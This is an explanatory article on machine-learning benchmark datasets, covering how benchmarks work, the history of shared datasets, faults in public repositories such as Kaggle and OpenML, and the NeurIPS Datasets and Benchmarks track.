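# Benchmark datasets in machine learning: public repositories and conference dataset tracks

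## What a benchmark dataset is and how machine learning came to rely on shared ones

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A dataset is a fixed, named collection of such examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them or recordings with their transcripts. A dataset becomes a benchmark when researchers agree to compare their methods on it in the same way. Since the late 1980s, benchmarks have been the field's main way of deciding which of two methods is better. Public websites called repositories store the datasets and let anyone download them. Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, has also reviewed and published papers about datasets in a separate track.

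### The four parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) defines a benchmark as a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split, a metric and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998 that is simple enough to show how a whole benchmark works.

The learning problem defines the input and the output the program should produce. In MNIST, the input is a small greyscale picture of one digit, and the program must name the digit, from 0 to 9. Each picture comes with its correct answer, called the label.

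The split divides the examples into a training set and a test set. The usual version of MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to the textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021). Researchers may use the training set however they like, but they keep the test set out of training and use it only to measure the result. This is because a program could memorise all 60,000 training answers and still fail on a new digit. The choice of which examples go in each set affects what the score measures. The US standards institute NIST, which supplied the raw images, had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups before splitting them again. Otherwise, a score would have partly measured how well a program handles a different group of writers.

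The metric turns a system's answers into one number. For a model $f$ and a test set of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 if the model's answer matches the label and 1 if it does not. On MNIST this is simply the share of test images that the model gets wrong. Nobody cares about those 10,000 images for their own sake, though. The number matters as an estimate of the error the model would make on an endless supply of new digits from the same source, and the uncertainty of that estimate shrinks with the square root of $n$: to halve it, one needs four times as many test images.

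The leaderboard ranks methods by their scores. For several years Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's makers, kept an informal one on his personal website. Hardt and Recht reprint a snapshot from February 1999. In it, a plain linear classifier gets 12.0% of the test images wrong, and a method that looks up the most similar training images gets 5.0% wrong. The best entry, a combination of neural networks (layered programs whose many numerical settings are adjusted in training), gets 0.7% wrong. A reader can see which method did best without knowing how any of them works. The runners-up got 0.8% wrong, a difference of about ten images from the best entry. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes in the whole test set, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

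A dataset can become a benchmark through repeated use, without a committee declaring it one. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) describe how this usually happens. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient or readily available, the team's model becomes well known, and later teams that want to claim an improvement have to report results on the same data. Researchers can therefore end up using a benchmark more from habit than because anyone judged that its examples represent the task well.

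### Training data, competitions and private tests

Many datasets are not benchmarks. A dataset used only for training needs no test set or metric, and the largest ones today, the web crawls used to train language models, have neither. A dataset can also serve both as a benchmark and as training data for other problems. For example, practitioners often train a model on the images of the ImageNet benchmark, described below, and then adapt it to a different problem.

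A competition uses the same parts as a benchmark but has an end date. In *Competition platforms*, Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) reserve "challenge" for a contest that closes with a final ranking and winners, and "benchmark" for comparison that continues indefinitely. Competition organisers also tend to guard the test data more closely. Kaggle, a company that hosts contests, ranks entrants during the contest on one hidden test set and picks the winner on a second, unused one. The best-known case is the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million in 2006 to anyone who could improve the company's film recommendations by 10%. Netflix released 100 million customer ratings and held back a private test set. A team reached the target in 2009 with a system of 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang recount that Netflix never put the system into service because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering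 work.

In a private evaluation, outsiders see neither the test examples nor, often, the scores. Orr and Kang give the example of companies whose image and music generators ask users to choose between outputs. These companies often keep the resulting evaluation data in-house for competitive reasons. Such a test may give the company exactly the information it needs, but nobody else can check it or enter a rival method. As a compromise, some competition platforms let organisers run submitted programs on their own machines, so that outsiders can compete on data they never see.

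### How shared datasets took hold

The first shared dataset in machine learning dates from 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people onto punch cards to test the character-recognition methods that various laboratories were proposing. One of those methods had a published accuracy of 78.4%, but Orr and Kang report that it reached only 19.6% on the new data. Woody Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, asked for the cards and ran his own experiment, training on 40 of the writers and testing on the other ten. This may be the earliest use of a training and test split. Highleyman then offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and shipping. Hardt and Recht think he sent fewer than twenty.

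The practice faded until DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, revived it. DARPA had funded artificial intelligence generously since the 1960s but had few ways to tell whether the work succeeded. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history based on interviews and archives, cite an official account that programme managers in the 1980s judged a project by how nervous the speaker looked. By the middle of that decade, expensive projects had not delivered what they promised, money was short, and speech recognition had an especially poor reputation.

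The remedy later became known as the common task framework. The agency chose a concrete task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and gave every team the same training data. NIST, a neutral body, then scored the teams' systems on data that no team had seen. Everyone learned the scores, and the teams had to share their methods. According to Koch and Peterson, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed the scheme in 1985 and his successor Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Orr and Kang instead credit Wayne and start in 1986, while Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, dates the underlying conventions to the 1970s.

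Only two systems entered the 1987 contest. Carnegie Mellon University's relied on hand-written rules about language, while the company BBN's was a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, and a year later it won clearly against a larger field. A crude count of correctly transcribed words had settled a dispute that years of argument had not. Researchers disliked the regular tests at first, and one compared them to being back in first grade. Within a few years, laboratories that had objected to two tests a year were testing themselves every hour, and some joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. Koch and Peterson stress that researchers also gave up control over which problems counted, which DARPA now decided, and that predictive accuracy displaced other qualities a scientist might value in a method, such as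 whether anyone can explain how it works.

Meanwhile, David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), was building a shared collection without an agency's backing. In 1987 he wanted to compare his algorithms with decision trees, a popular rival family, and thought it ridiculous that the field had no common store of data. He began with datasets that a fellow student had gathered, put them on a public file server and, as he recalled for UCI (2019), waited until he had at least 25 before publicising it. By March 1990, *UCI Repository Of Machine Learning Databases* (Aha, 1990) listed 48 datasets, totalling less than six megabytes. One had only 15 examples, and a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms was considered large. Aha was already dealing with issues that repositories face today. He asked donors for documentation, kept poorly described datasets in a separate directory, restricted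 access to three medical datasets at the donor's request and told users whom to cite.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository let any researcher compare new results with old ones on the same task, which DARPA had already made possible for its contractors. Complaints followed quickly. Aha recalled that at a major conference in 1995, the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta attacked the repository for allowing researchers to publish dull papers that each slightly varied a known algorithm and slightly improved the score.

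ImageNet brought the method to a far larger scale. The name refers to both a database of labelled photographs and a yearly competition. The database's makers gathered the photographs from image searches, and some 49,000 online workers in 167 countries labelled them. The competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ran from 2010 to 2017 on a subset of the database with 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. Because a photograph may show several objects while its label names only one, the rules in ImageNet (2012) allowed a program five guesses per image and counted an error only if all five were wrong. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' closing presentation, lists the number of entries and the best classification result for each year.

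| Year | Entries | Lowest classification error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 28% |
| 2011 | 15 | 26% |
| 2012 | 29 | 16% |
| 2013 | 81 | 12% |
| 2014 | 123 | 7% |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 172 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.3% |

AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, caused the drop in 2012. Neural networks had been out of favour for a decade because they were slow and awkward to train. AlexNet's design differed little from one that LeCun had published in 1989, but its makers used graphics cards, which let them build a much bigger network, with 60 million adjustable parameters, and train it on more than a million images. It beat every other kind of method by over ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson, who tracked publication rates for different techniques from 1993 to 2018, find that work on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many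 layers) rose sharply in 2013 while work on the alternatives stayed flat.

It is harder to say how much of that ImageNet caused. Koch and Peterson themselves note that neural networks were also doing increasingly well on other image datasets and in language processing at the time, and fast hardware would have reached researchers without a contest. The competition's particular contribution was enough labelled data for a large network to show its advantage, and a scoreboard that sceptics already accepted.

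### Why conferences matter

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at annual conferences, whereas most other scientists use journals. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is among the most prestigious of these conferences. Authors submit papers by a fixed date. Reviewers, mostly researchers in the same field, assess the papers, area chairs weigh the reviews, and more senior chairs oversee the decisions. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference accepted about one in four of the 2025 papers.

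Institutions treat a place in the NeurIPS programme as a credential. MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, advertises that its members have 110 papers at this December's meeting, 94 of them in the main conference. Researchers also present papers there that have already passed journal review, in order to reach an audience, and NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 of these for the same meeting. These examples show what researchers and their employers think is worth announcing, but they don't measure how much a NeurIPS paper counts when a university or company hires.

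Benchmarks affect researchers' careers through peer review. Koch and Peterson argue that beating all previous scores gradually became almost a requirement for acceptance at the main venues, though never a guarantee of it. The safest course for a young researcher was then to improve the current best method slightly, a practice much like the one Saitta had complained about in 1995. Koch and Peterson also think peer review is losing its importance, because a benchmark result is quicker to check than an argument and large company laboratories submit papers only occasionally. But the growth in submissions suggests that most researchers still want the approval of peer review.

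A system that rewards high scores offers little to the people who make the benchmarks, because a new dataset doesn't beat any record. NeurIPS responded in 2021 by creating its Datasets and Benchmarks track, where the dataset or evaluation itself can be the contribution under review. It renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets in 2026.

Public repositories and dataset tracks raise the questions of what they add to research and what harm or distortion they cause. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all the criticism of benchmarks: that they narrow research, invite gaming, perpetuate social biases and rely on poorly rewarded labour. He also argues that anyone who believes artificial intelligence has progressed must admit that benchmarks have in some sense worked. He thinks there is still no scientific explanation of why they did, given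 that researchers broke the statisticians' first rule, to keep the test set locked away, and put it on the internet for everyone to use.

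## Public data repositories: what they do and how their errors spread

Researchers usually download the shared test sets that Hardt describes from a public website. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) define a benchmark data repository as one that helps people find and use datasets for evaluating machine-learning models. They work at Irvine and curate datasets themselves.

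Machine-learning researchers often search these repositories for any dataset of a certain shape, such as measurements taken at many places over time, on which they can run a given type of method. A biologist searching a biology archive, by contrast, wants data about a particular organism. The machine-learning researchers may know nothing about the subject of the data, so they may not notice when something in it is wrong.

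### Who may add a dataset

Repositories differ mainly in who may add a dataset and whether anyone checks it first. Curated archives do check. UCI, which grew out of Aha's file server, takes datasets from donors and has curators who maintain the collection. PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, is stricter. According to *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024), its editors vet each submission and may send it back if the expected documentation is missing.

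OpenML and Hugging Face let users upload datasets with little or no checking beforehand. OpenML is the main source of tables, the kind of data kept in a spreadsheet, for research on prediction methods. One recent comparison drew 300 datasets from it. OpenML's maintainers mark some datasets as verified, but Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* that researchers tend to take the quality of the rest for granted too. Hugging Face, a company whose site also distributes trained models, gives uploaders a template for describing their data but does not require them to complete it.

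Kaggle runs competitions and also hosts datasets that anyone can upload. It has over 550,000 datasets and 28 million users, according to *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, an article in The Medical Republic, an Australian news site for doctors. That is more than 11,000 times as many datasets as Aha listed in 1990. Kaggle relies on uploaders to describe their data and on users to report problems. In a paper, "a Kaggle dataset" may refer to contest data that a hospital prepared or a file that a stranger uploaded.

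An index of results mainly records scores. The best known was Papers with Code, which worked like a wiki. It linked papers to their code and sorted results by task, dataset and metric, so a user could find, for example, which paper had the best score for image classification on ImageNet. The site had more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and over 1,000 tasks, according to Coursera, an online course company, which cites a blog post by Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators. These figures date from before the site closed, so the final totals may have been higher.

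### The closing of Papers with Code

Meta, which had acquired Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. The address now redirects to Hugging Face's trending papers page, which links papers to code but has no leaderboards. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), users also lost the API for querying results, but a frozen copy of the data is still available. CodeSOTA offers its own leaderboards as a replacement, so it has an interest in describing the loss as large, but Coursera confirms the date and that the data survives.

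The frozen copy shows who led on a benchmark in mid-2025, but readers can't use it to check newer claims to a record. Several sites now cover parts of the old service. Niels Rogge, of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote in June 2026 that he was reviving it with AI agents that read papers and generate the leaderboards. He was checking the results himself and had so far covered only prominent papers. Automation makes it easy to extract scores, but a person still has to confirm that two papers used the same test set and metric.

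The closure also removed the site's dataset pages, including one that Longjohn and colleagues had cited as a good example a year earlier, in 2024. They praised the page because it clearly warned that the makers of an offensive image collection had withdrawn it.

### Finding, citing and correcting datasets

UCI lets visitors filter datasets by type of task, and Hugging Face records details such as the language of a text. Good search could spread research over more datasets, since researchers otherwise tend to pick whatever earlier papers used. But search can also steer people badly. Kaggle automatically gives each dataset a usability score, based on what it calls completeness, credibility and compatibility, and ranks search results by it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that an uploader can declare that a dataset will never be updated and still score highly. The box for the data's origin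 may contain something as vague as "uses internet sources". A high score therefore shows that the uploader filled in the form, but is little evidence that the answers are good.

A repository can also issue a DOI, a permanent code that still leads to a dataset if its web address changes. Kaggle and Hugging Face both offer DOIs, which let people cite a dataset and trace which papers used it. OpenML goes further and counts downloads and experiments. Many of the most famous datasets have no DOI. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues looked up the original source of 30 heavily cited datasets and found that most of the image and text ones were on their authors' or universities' websites, where a link can stop working when someone changes jobs. Without a DOI, nobody can reliably find the people who used a dataset that turns out to have a fault.

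Version numbers matter for a similar reason, as the Iris dataset shows. It contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and generations of students have practised on it. In 1999 James Bezdek and colleagues reported that several versions were in circulation. The 90th flower has a petal length of 4 centimetres in the original and 5 in one variant, and another variant has wrong values for the 35th and 38th flowers. Longjohn and colleagues conclude that published scores on Iris are not necessarily comparable. The effect is probably small, since classifying one more flower correctly raises accuracy over the whole set by only 0.67 percentage points, but a reader of an old paper cannot tell which version it used.

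Version numbers can mislead too. OpenML gives the next number to any later upload with the same name, even if the uploader has processed the data instead of correcting it. According to Tschalzev and colleagues, this led Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues to use processed copies of several datasets instead of the originals in an influential benchmark of tabular data they compiled in 2022.

Even a proper correction may not reach the people who need it. UCI has hosted the German Credit dataset since 1994. It describes customers of a German bank, and the task is to classify each as a good or bad credit risk. Eight of its variables came with wrong or jumbled descriptions. For housing, the correct code is 3 for owners, 2 for renters and 1 for people who live rent-free. The documentation gave 2, 1 and 3, so anyone who relied on it took renters for owners. The statistician Ulrike Grömping tracked down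 early papers on the data, worked out the correct codes and in 2019 donated a repaired version as South German Credit. Researchers nevertheless kept using the 1994 version, which stayed in the repository under its familiar name.

The harm this did depends on how the data was used. A program that learns only from the codes is just as accurate when their descriptions are swapped, so many published scores on German Credit may be sound. But a researcher who used the program to explain which customers default, or to test whether it treats renters unfairly, would have drawn false conclusions about real groups of people.

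A dataset also needs a stated task. Each task on OpenML names the column to predict in a dataset and fixes the split into training and test sets. Without a clearly stated task, researchers may predict the wrong column, as happened with another UCI dataset, BUPA Liver Disorders. Each row gives a person's results on five blood tests and the number of alcoholic drinks the person had per day, which was the quantity to predict. The makers had added a last column only to mark which rows belonged in the training set, but the documentation did not make this clear. Many highly cited papers trained programs to predict that column as though it showed who had liver disease. In 2016 Richard Forsyth, who had donated the data, and James McDermott showed that these results were meaningless.

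Even when a dataset names the right target column, a program should not use some of the other columns because they reveal the answer, for example by recording the same outcome in another form. OpenML lets uploaders mark such columns so that users ignore them, but the marks are often missing. Tschalzev and colleagues found three datasets with this fault in the Grinsztajn benchmark, in addition to those already reported. Every method scored too high on the affected datasets, and the ranking of the methods often changed once the researchers removed these columns.

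### How a weak baseline misled later studies

Correct data with a correct split can still produce a misleading benchmark. One example comes from the long-running argument over whether boosted trees or neural networks work better on data in tables. Boosted-tree programs, such as the popular XGBoost, add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.

In 2023 Duncan McElfresh and colleagues compared both kinds on 196 OpenML datasets and selected 36 difficult ones as a benchmark called TabZilla. They ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better. A multilayer perceptron, the simplest type of neural network, did poorly.

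Before training, a researcher has to choose settings such as the number of layers. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is training data held back for this purpose. The TabZilla team tried at most 30 combinations per method, under tight limits on time and memory, and used a single validation set. If that set is small, a poor combination can score best by luck.

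Tschalzev and colleagues kept the datasets, test sets and models, and changed only this procedure. They first tried 100 combinations without the tight limits. Then they also replaced the single validation set with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts and uses each in turn for validation. The table shows their results beside the original ones. Log loss measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the right answers and penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so lower is again better.

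| Method and procedure | Average rank | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, original | 10.79 | 0.96 |
| Neural network, 100 trials, single validation set | 6.09 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, 100 trials, five-fold | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| XGBoost, original | 5.56 | 0.39 |
| XGBoost, 100 trials, single validation set | 4.13 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost, 100 trials, five-fold | 1.77 | 0.34 |

The plain network rose from the lower half of the ranking to almost level with XGBoost. Better choice of settings explains only part of the gain, because in the five-fold runs Tschalzev and colleagues averaged the predictions of the five models they had trained, and averaging usually improves predictions by itself. They also left the other rivals in the ranking at their original settings. The rank of 2.1 shows that the original study badly underestimated the network, but it does not mean the network is the second-best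 method for tables.

The correction mattered most for the explanations that McElfresh and colleagues had drawn from their scores. They had looked for dataset properties that correlated with the gap between the best neural network and the best tree method. On the 36 datasets, the gap had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratio of a dataset's size to its number of columns, and −0.85 with the frequency of the rarest class. With the better procedure, these correlations changed to −0.02 and 0.18, and no strong pattern remained.

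The TabZilla team had published all its results, and by then researchers had compared new methods only with those original scores in at least five later papers. A method could beat the scores and still be no better than a well-tuned network of the simplest kind. Researchers had used the same OpenML tasks for years, so somebody had probably already obtained much better scores, but a newcomer had nowhere to find them. OpenML has leaderboards, but on most datasets the last entry is years old. Tschalzev and colleagues do not blame the repository for the mistake, but they argue that a strong reference score beside each dataset would have exposed it.

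### Copies of medical images

Datasets can change as people copy them, as happened with the ISIC archive of skin-lesion photographs, which researchers use to train programs that recognise melanoma. Its datasets take up 38 gigabytes. In May 2024 Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues counted 640 related datasets on Kaggle, totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Hugging Face had another 27. Some uploaders had cropped the images or added outlines of the lesions, which can be useful. Others had left out the source and the licence, even in versions with about 13,000 downloads. The researchers also found 350 Kaggle datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain-tumour scans. A dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, apparently because a heart dataset and a lung dataset share the abbreviation ACDC.

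Copies of medical image datasets often lose the patient identifiers that show which images belong to the same person. A patient may contribute dozens of images, and if these are split between the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found clear patient information for only six of ten widely used medical datasets, even in their original form.

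In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined a popular Kaggle collection of 7,023 brain-tumour images, which its maker had assembled from three earlier sources. For 28.8% of the test images, they found a near-identical image in the training set. This is a form of contamination, the presence of test examples or close copies of them in a model's training data. The collection also contained 82.9% of the images in a second Kaggle collection, which some papers use as if it were independent. Neither collection included patient identifiers, but one of the original sources did. Vangala and colleagues matched images back to that source and found that its 3,064 images came from only 233 patients. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% showed a patient who also appeared in the training set.

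When the researchers removed every duplicated test image, the balanced accuracy of nine types of network (their accuracy averaged over the classes) changed by less than one percentage point on average. The remaining test images had other faults. Most of those that could be traced came from patients in the training set, and the tumour scans and healthy scans came largely from different sources. A simple program that used only file properties, such as dimensions and size, separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. The networks did not have access to these properties, because the researchers resized every image first, but they could pick up other traces of the source, such as typical brightness or framing. A score that holds up after duplicates are removed is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned to recognise tumours.

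Such faults can also arise without copying. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) reports similar checks on six collections of breast X-rays, three of which failed at least one check. In one collection, the suspicious and normal cases had no image sizes in common, so a program could tell them apart by size alone. This was true of both the Kaggle copy and a separate local copy.

The duplicates spread further when research groups merge public datasets to get enough images for large models. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) gathered about 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They gave each scan a perceptual hash, a short code designed to be similar for similar images, and also traced duplicates by hand. They found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs involving 65,000 scans, or about one scan in nine.

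Datasets can pass through long chains of reuse. A set of liver scans called LiTS circulates under a second name as part of another dataset. Two larger collections, AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, also include LiTS. AbdomenAtlas, which is larger still, later included both collections, so the same scans could enter it by two routes. Among training images, a duplicate mostly makes the dataset look bigger than it is. The greater danger is that someone trains a model on one collection and tests it on another that contains the same scans. Two collections that look independent, FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas, both contain the scans of a third dataset, AutoPET.

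Estimates of how much data is duplicated vary with the method. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) estimates that about 6% of 541,000 brain scans are duplicates, but counts only whole datasets that are clearly copies or variants of others. Hashing finds more duplicates but can also raise false alarms. Vangala and colleagues tested a common form of hashing on ordinary chest X-rays, which all look much alike, and it wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a collection without duplicates.

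### Clinical models built on data of unknown origin

Nobody has been able to trace some medical datasets on Kaggle to an original source. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked two tables of patient data, one about stroke and the other about diabetes, against nine questions about origin from TRIPOD+AI. TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. Both tables scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works. Neither had any record of when, where, why or how the data were collected.

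The tables also look odd because they contain thousands of repeated patient records and very few gaps, whereas real hospital data usually have many gaps. Gibson and colleagues say only that they could not verify the data as authentic, which does not prove that someone invented them. But the lack of any known patients behind the numbers is enough to rule out using the data for a model meant to guide treatment.

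The researchers found 125 published studies that had built prediction models on one of the two tables. They found evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations, and that two online stroke calculators were still publicly available in July 2026. These findings don't show that any patient was harmed, and most of the 125 models probably never reached a clinic. But a doctor who finds one of the calculators can't easily tell that its risk estimates may be based on invented patient data.

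*‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), published by Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn research, describes how the data gained credibility. Papers that gave an origin for the stroke table disagreed about it. Two papers named clinics in Bangladesh, another named the World Health Organization and another named the consulting firm McKinsey. When Gibson and his supervisor Adrian Barnett publicly questioned one study, an author replied by listing 25 other articles that had used the same data. Later, researchers who had used the stroke table in a preprint defended their choice by pointing out that more than 100 articles had used it, a figure they took from Barnett's own work exposing the dataset.

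Review articles can spread the errors further. Gibson and colleagues found 86 reviews that cited the models. Barnett calls this laundering, because few readers of a review check the data behind each study. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, shows how easily this can happen. It included ten articles that used Kaggle data and three that used electronic health records, though the ten did not necessarily all use the suspect table.

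Collections of photographs have caused similar trouble. One on Kaggle, supposedly of stroke patients, included Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney, along with people who had Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. A study in *Scientific Reports* used it to train a stroke detector. Another collection contained more than 2,900 photographs of children, labelled as autistic or not. Medical Brief reports that a retired engineer took them from websites in 2019. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, gives an estimate that over 90 papers had used the collection by December 2025. By then, a reviewer's objection had led to many retractions.

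A curated source does not guarantee sensible use either. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found that 60 had used one UCI dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. All 60 detected disease that patients already had and could not predict who would become ill, which doctors would need to know to prevent kidney disease.

### Whether a host should check what it stores

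Repository operators disagree about how far their duties go. Zenodo and Mendeley, which are general research data archives, provide storage and do not review content. Kaggle takes a similar view of quality. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the stroke and diabetes tables broke no rules and that synthetic data are legitimate on the site. The spokesperson added that people should use such datasets to develop and compare methods, not as evidence for medical decisions. When Gibson reported his concerns, a representative said the company was working on ways to make synthetic data more visible, but that it was unclear what response he wanted.

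There are good reasons for repositories not to restrict or review everything they host. Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity at the University of the West of England, warns against locking data away, citing an open collection of skin images that helps doctors diagnose rare conditions. Review also takes labour and expertise. Spending an hour on each of Kaggle's 550,000 datasets would take one person about 300 years of full-time work, and few people could judge both bank records and brain scans well. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician at KU Leuven, accepts that repositories cannot control what people do with their data, but thinks they should improve the documentation.

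Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to do more, arguing that they are well placed to carry out at least basic ethical checks because they sit between a dataset's makers and its users. Kaggle's practice supports this argument. It does more than store data, since it influences which datasets researchers choose by ranking them in search, tagging some as well documented and giving badges to people who upload popular ones.

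Kaggle does remove datasets for other reasons, such as copyright. Barnett tried for months to persuade it that the supposed stroke photographs were scientifically worthless, but failed. He then discovered that four of them came from a Canadian dental journal. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle took the collection down in July, after the journal complained about copyright. Kaggle notified the uploader, but visitors see only an error page, so researchers who have already downloaded the pictures don't learn why they were removed. The stroke table stayed online, although by 10 July journals had retracted seven articles that used it or the diabetes table.

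Most proposed fixes start with better documentation. Gibson and colleagues want repositories and journals to require a statement of where data came from, and Kaggle to remove both tables. Kirchhoff and colleagues have designed a short standard record for merged medical datasets, in which the makers list their sources, known overlaps and the duplicates they removed. Getting people to fill in such records is difficult. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found many empty fields on Kaggle and Hugging Face, even after both had adopted Croissant, a common format for describing datasets. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, explain that dataset makers often treat documentation as optional and leave it until last. Compulsory fields would help only if someone also rejected vague answers such as "uses internet sources".

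Some checks don't need the uploader's cooperation. Kirchhoff and colleagues published their hashes online so that anyone can test whether a new set of scans overlaps with the 1,034 they examined. A host could run a similar comparison on every upload and link each copy to its source. Vangala and colleagues recommend their test on file properties, which takes minutes and would have exposed the fault in the brain-tumour collections. Neither method would have caught the stroke table, because software cannot tell whether a row of numbers describes a real patient.

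Proposals for overseeing the datasets in repositories differ on who should do the work. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest two roles modelled on Wikipedia's shared governance: administrators who check licences, identifiers and documentation when a dataset arrives, and stewards who monitor it afterwards. They want these to be permanent, paid posts because unpaid dataset makers already have too much to do. Longjohn and colleagues propose volunteer editors, as at some academic journals, or a requirement that each dataset come with a peer-reviewed paper. For OpenML, Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that experts define a default task for each important dataset, including how to prepare the data, how to validate a model and what score a strong method reaches. A "verified task" tag would mark the approved tasks.

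Most of these schemes become practical if the host starts with the most widely used datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues propose this, beginning with one established benchmark. Kaggle could do the same for medical data, because it can see which files are popular. The stroke table would then have reached the front of the queue years ago. Felix Ritchie, a colleague of Green's, proposes a register of validated datasets and wants journals to refuse medical papers that use any other data, though this would also exclude honest work on data that nobody has had time to validate.

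No one knows how many other popular datasets have such faults, since Gibson and colleagues chose two datasets that already looked suspicious. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the problem is enormous or whether they happened to find a few bad ones.

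## The case for a separate track for dataset papers, and how far it has spread

Longjohn and colleagues suggest that every dataset come with a peer-reviewed paper, but this only works if respected journals or conferences will publish such papers. NeurIPS rarely did until 2021, when Joaquin Vanschoren, who had earlier founded OpenML, and Serena Yeung, a computer scientist at Stanford, launched a separate track for them.

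### The founders' argument

Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, made a case that has four steps:

1. Good models need good data. Researchers who can't find a suitable dataset use whatever is convenient, such as toy problems or biased data, and their results then mislead people.
2. NeurIPS published very little work on data. In recent years it had accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on proposing new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets.
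3. The conference's guidelines were partly to blame, because they suited papers about algorithms better than papers about data.
4. A track with its own guidelines would therefore get more of this work published.

One complaint about the guidelines was that NeurIPS hid authors' names from reviewers, even though a dataset often sits on a website that identifies its makers, and they can't always move it to an anonymous one. The other was that reviewers need to check things about a dataset that don't apply to an algorithm, namely how the authors collected the data, whether it is biased and whether it will stay online.

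Vanschoren and Yeung also blamed incentives. They argued that reviewers favoured record scores and that evaluations on lesser-known data from real applications were harder to publish. Reviewers could learn from new guidelines what to look for in a dataset, but guidelines alone could not make researchers admire the people who build datasets.

### Whether there was a shortage

The founders supported their claim that researchers rely on poor data by citing *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of earlier studies. The survey described well-known face datasets with too few darker-skinned people, and reading tests that programs could still answer correctly after researchers had scrambled the words. The makers of face datasets often failed to explain how their annotators had assigned people to racial and gender categories.

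These studies are good evidence that faulty datasets mislead researchers, but weaker evidence that the field needed more dataset papers. Paullada and colleagues object mainly to how carelessly people collect, label and describe data, and a conference that published hundreds of careless datasets would make this worse. Their survey therefore supports the extra checks more directly than the extra papers. Vanschoren and Yeung wanted both, and required authors to submit a full account of how they had collected the data, what it contained, how others should use it and who would maintain it.

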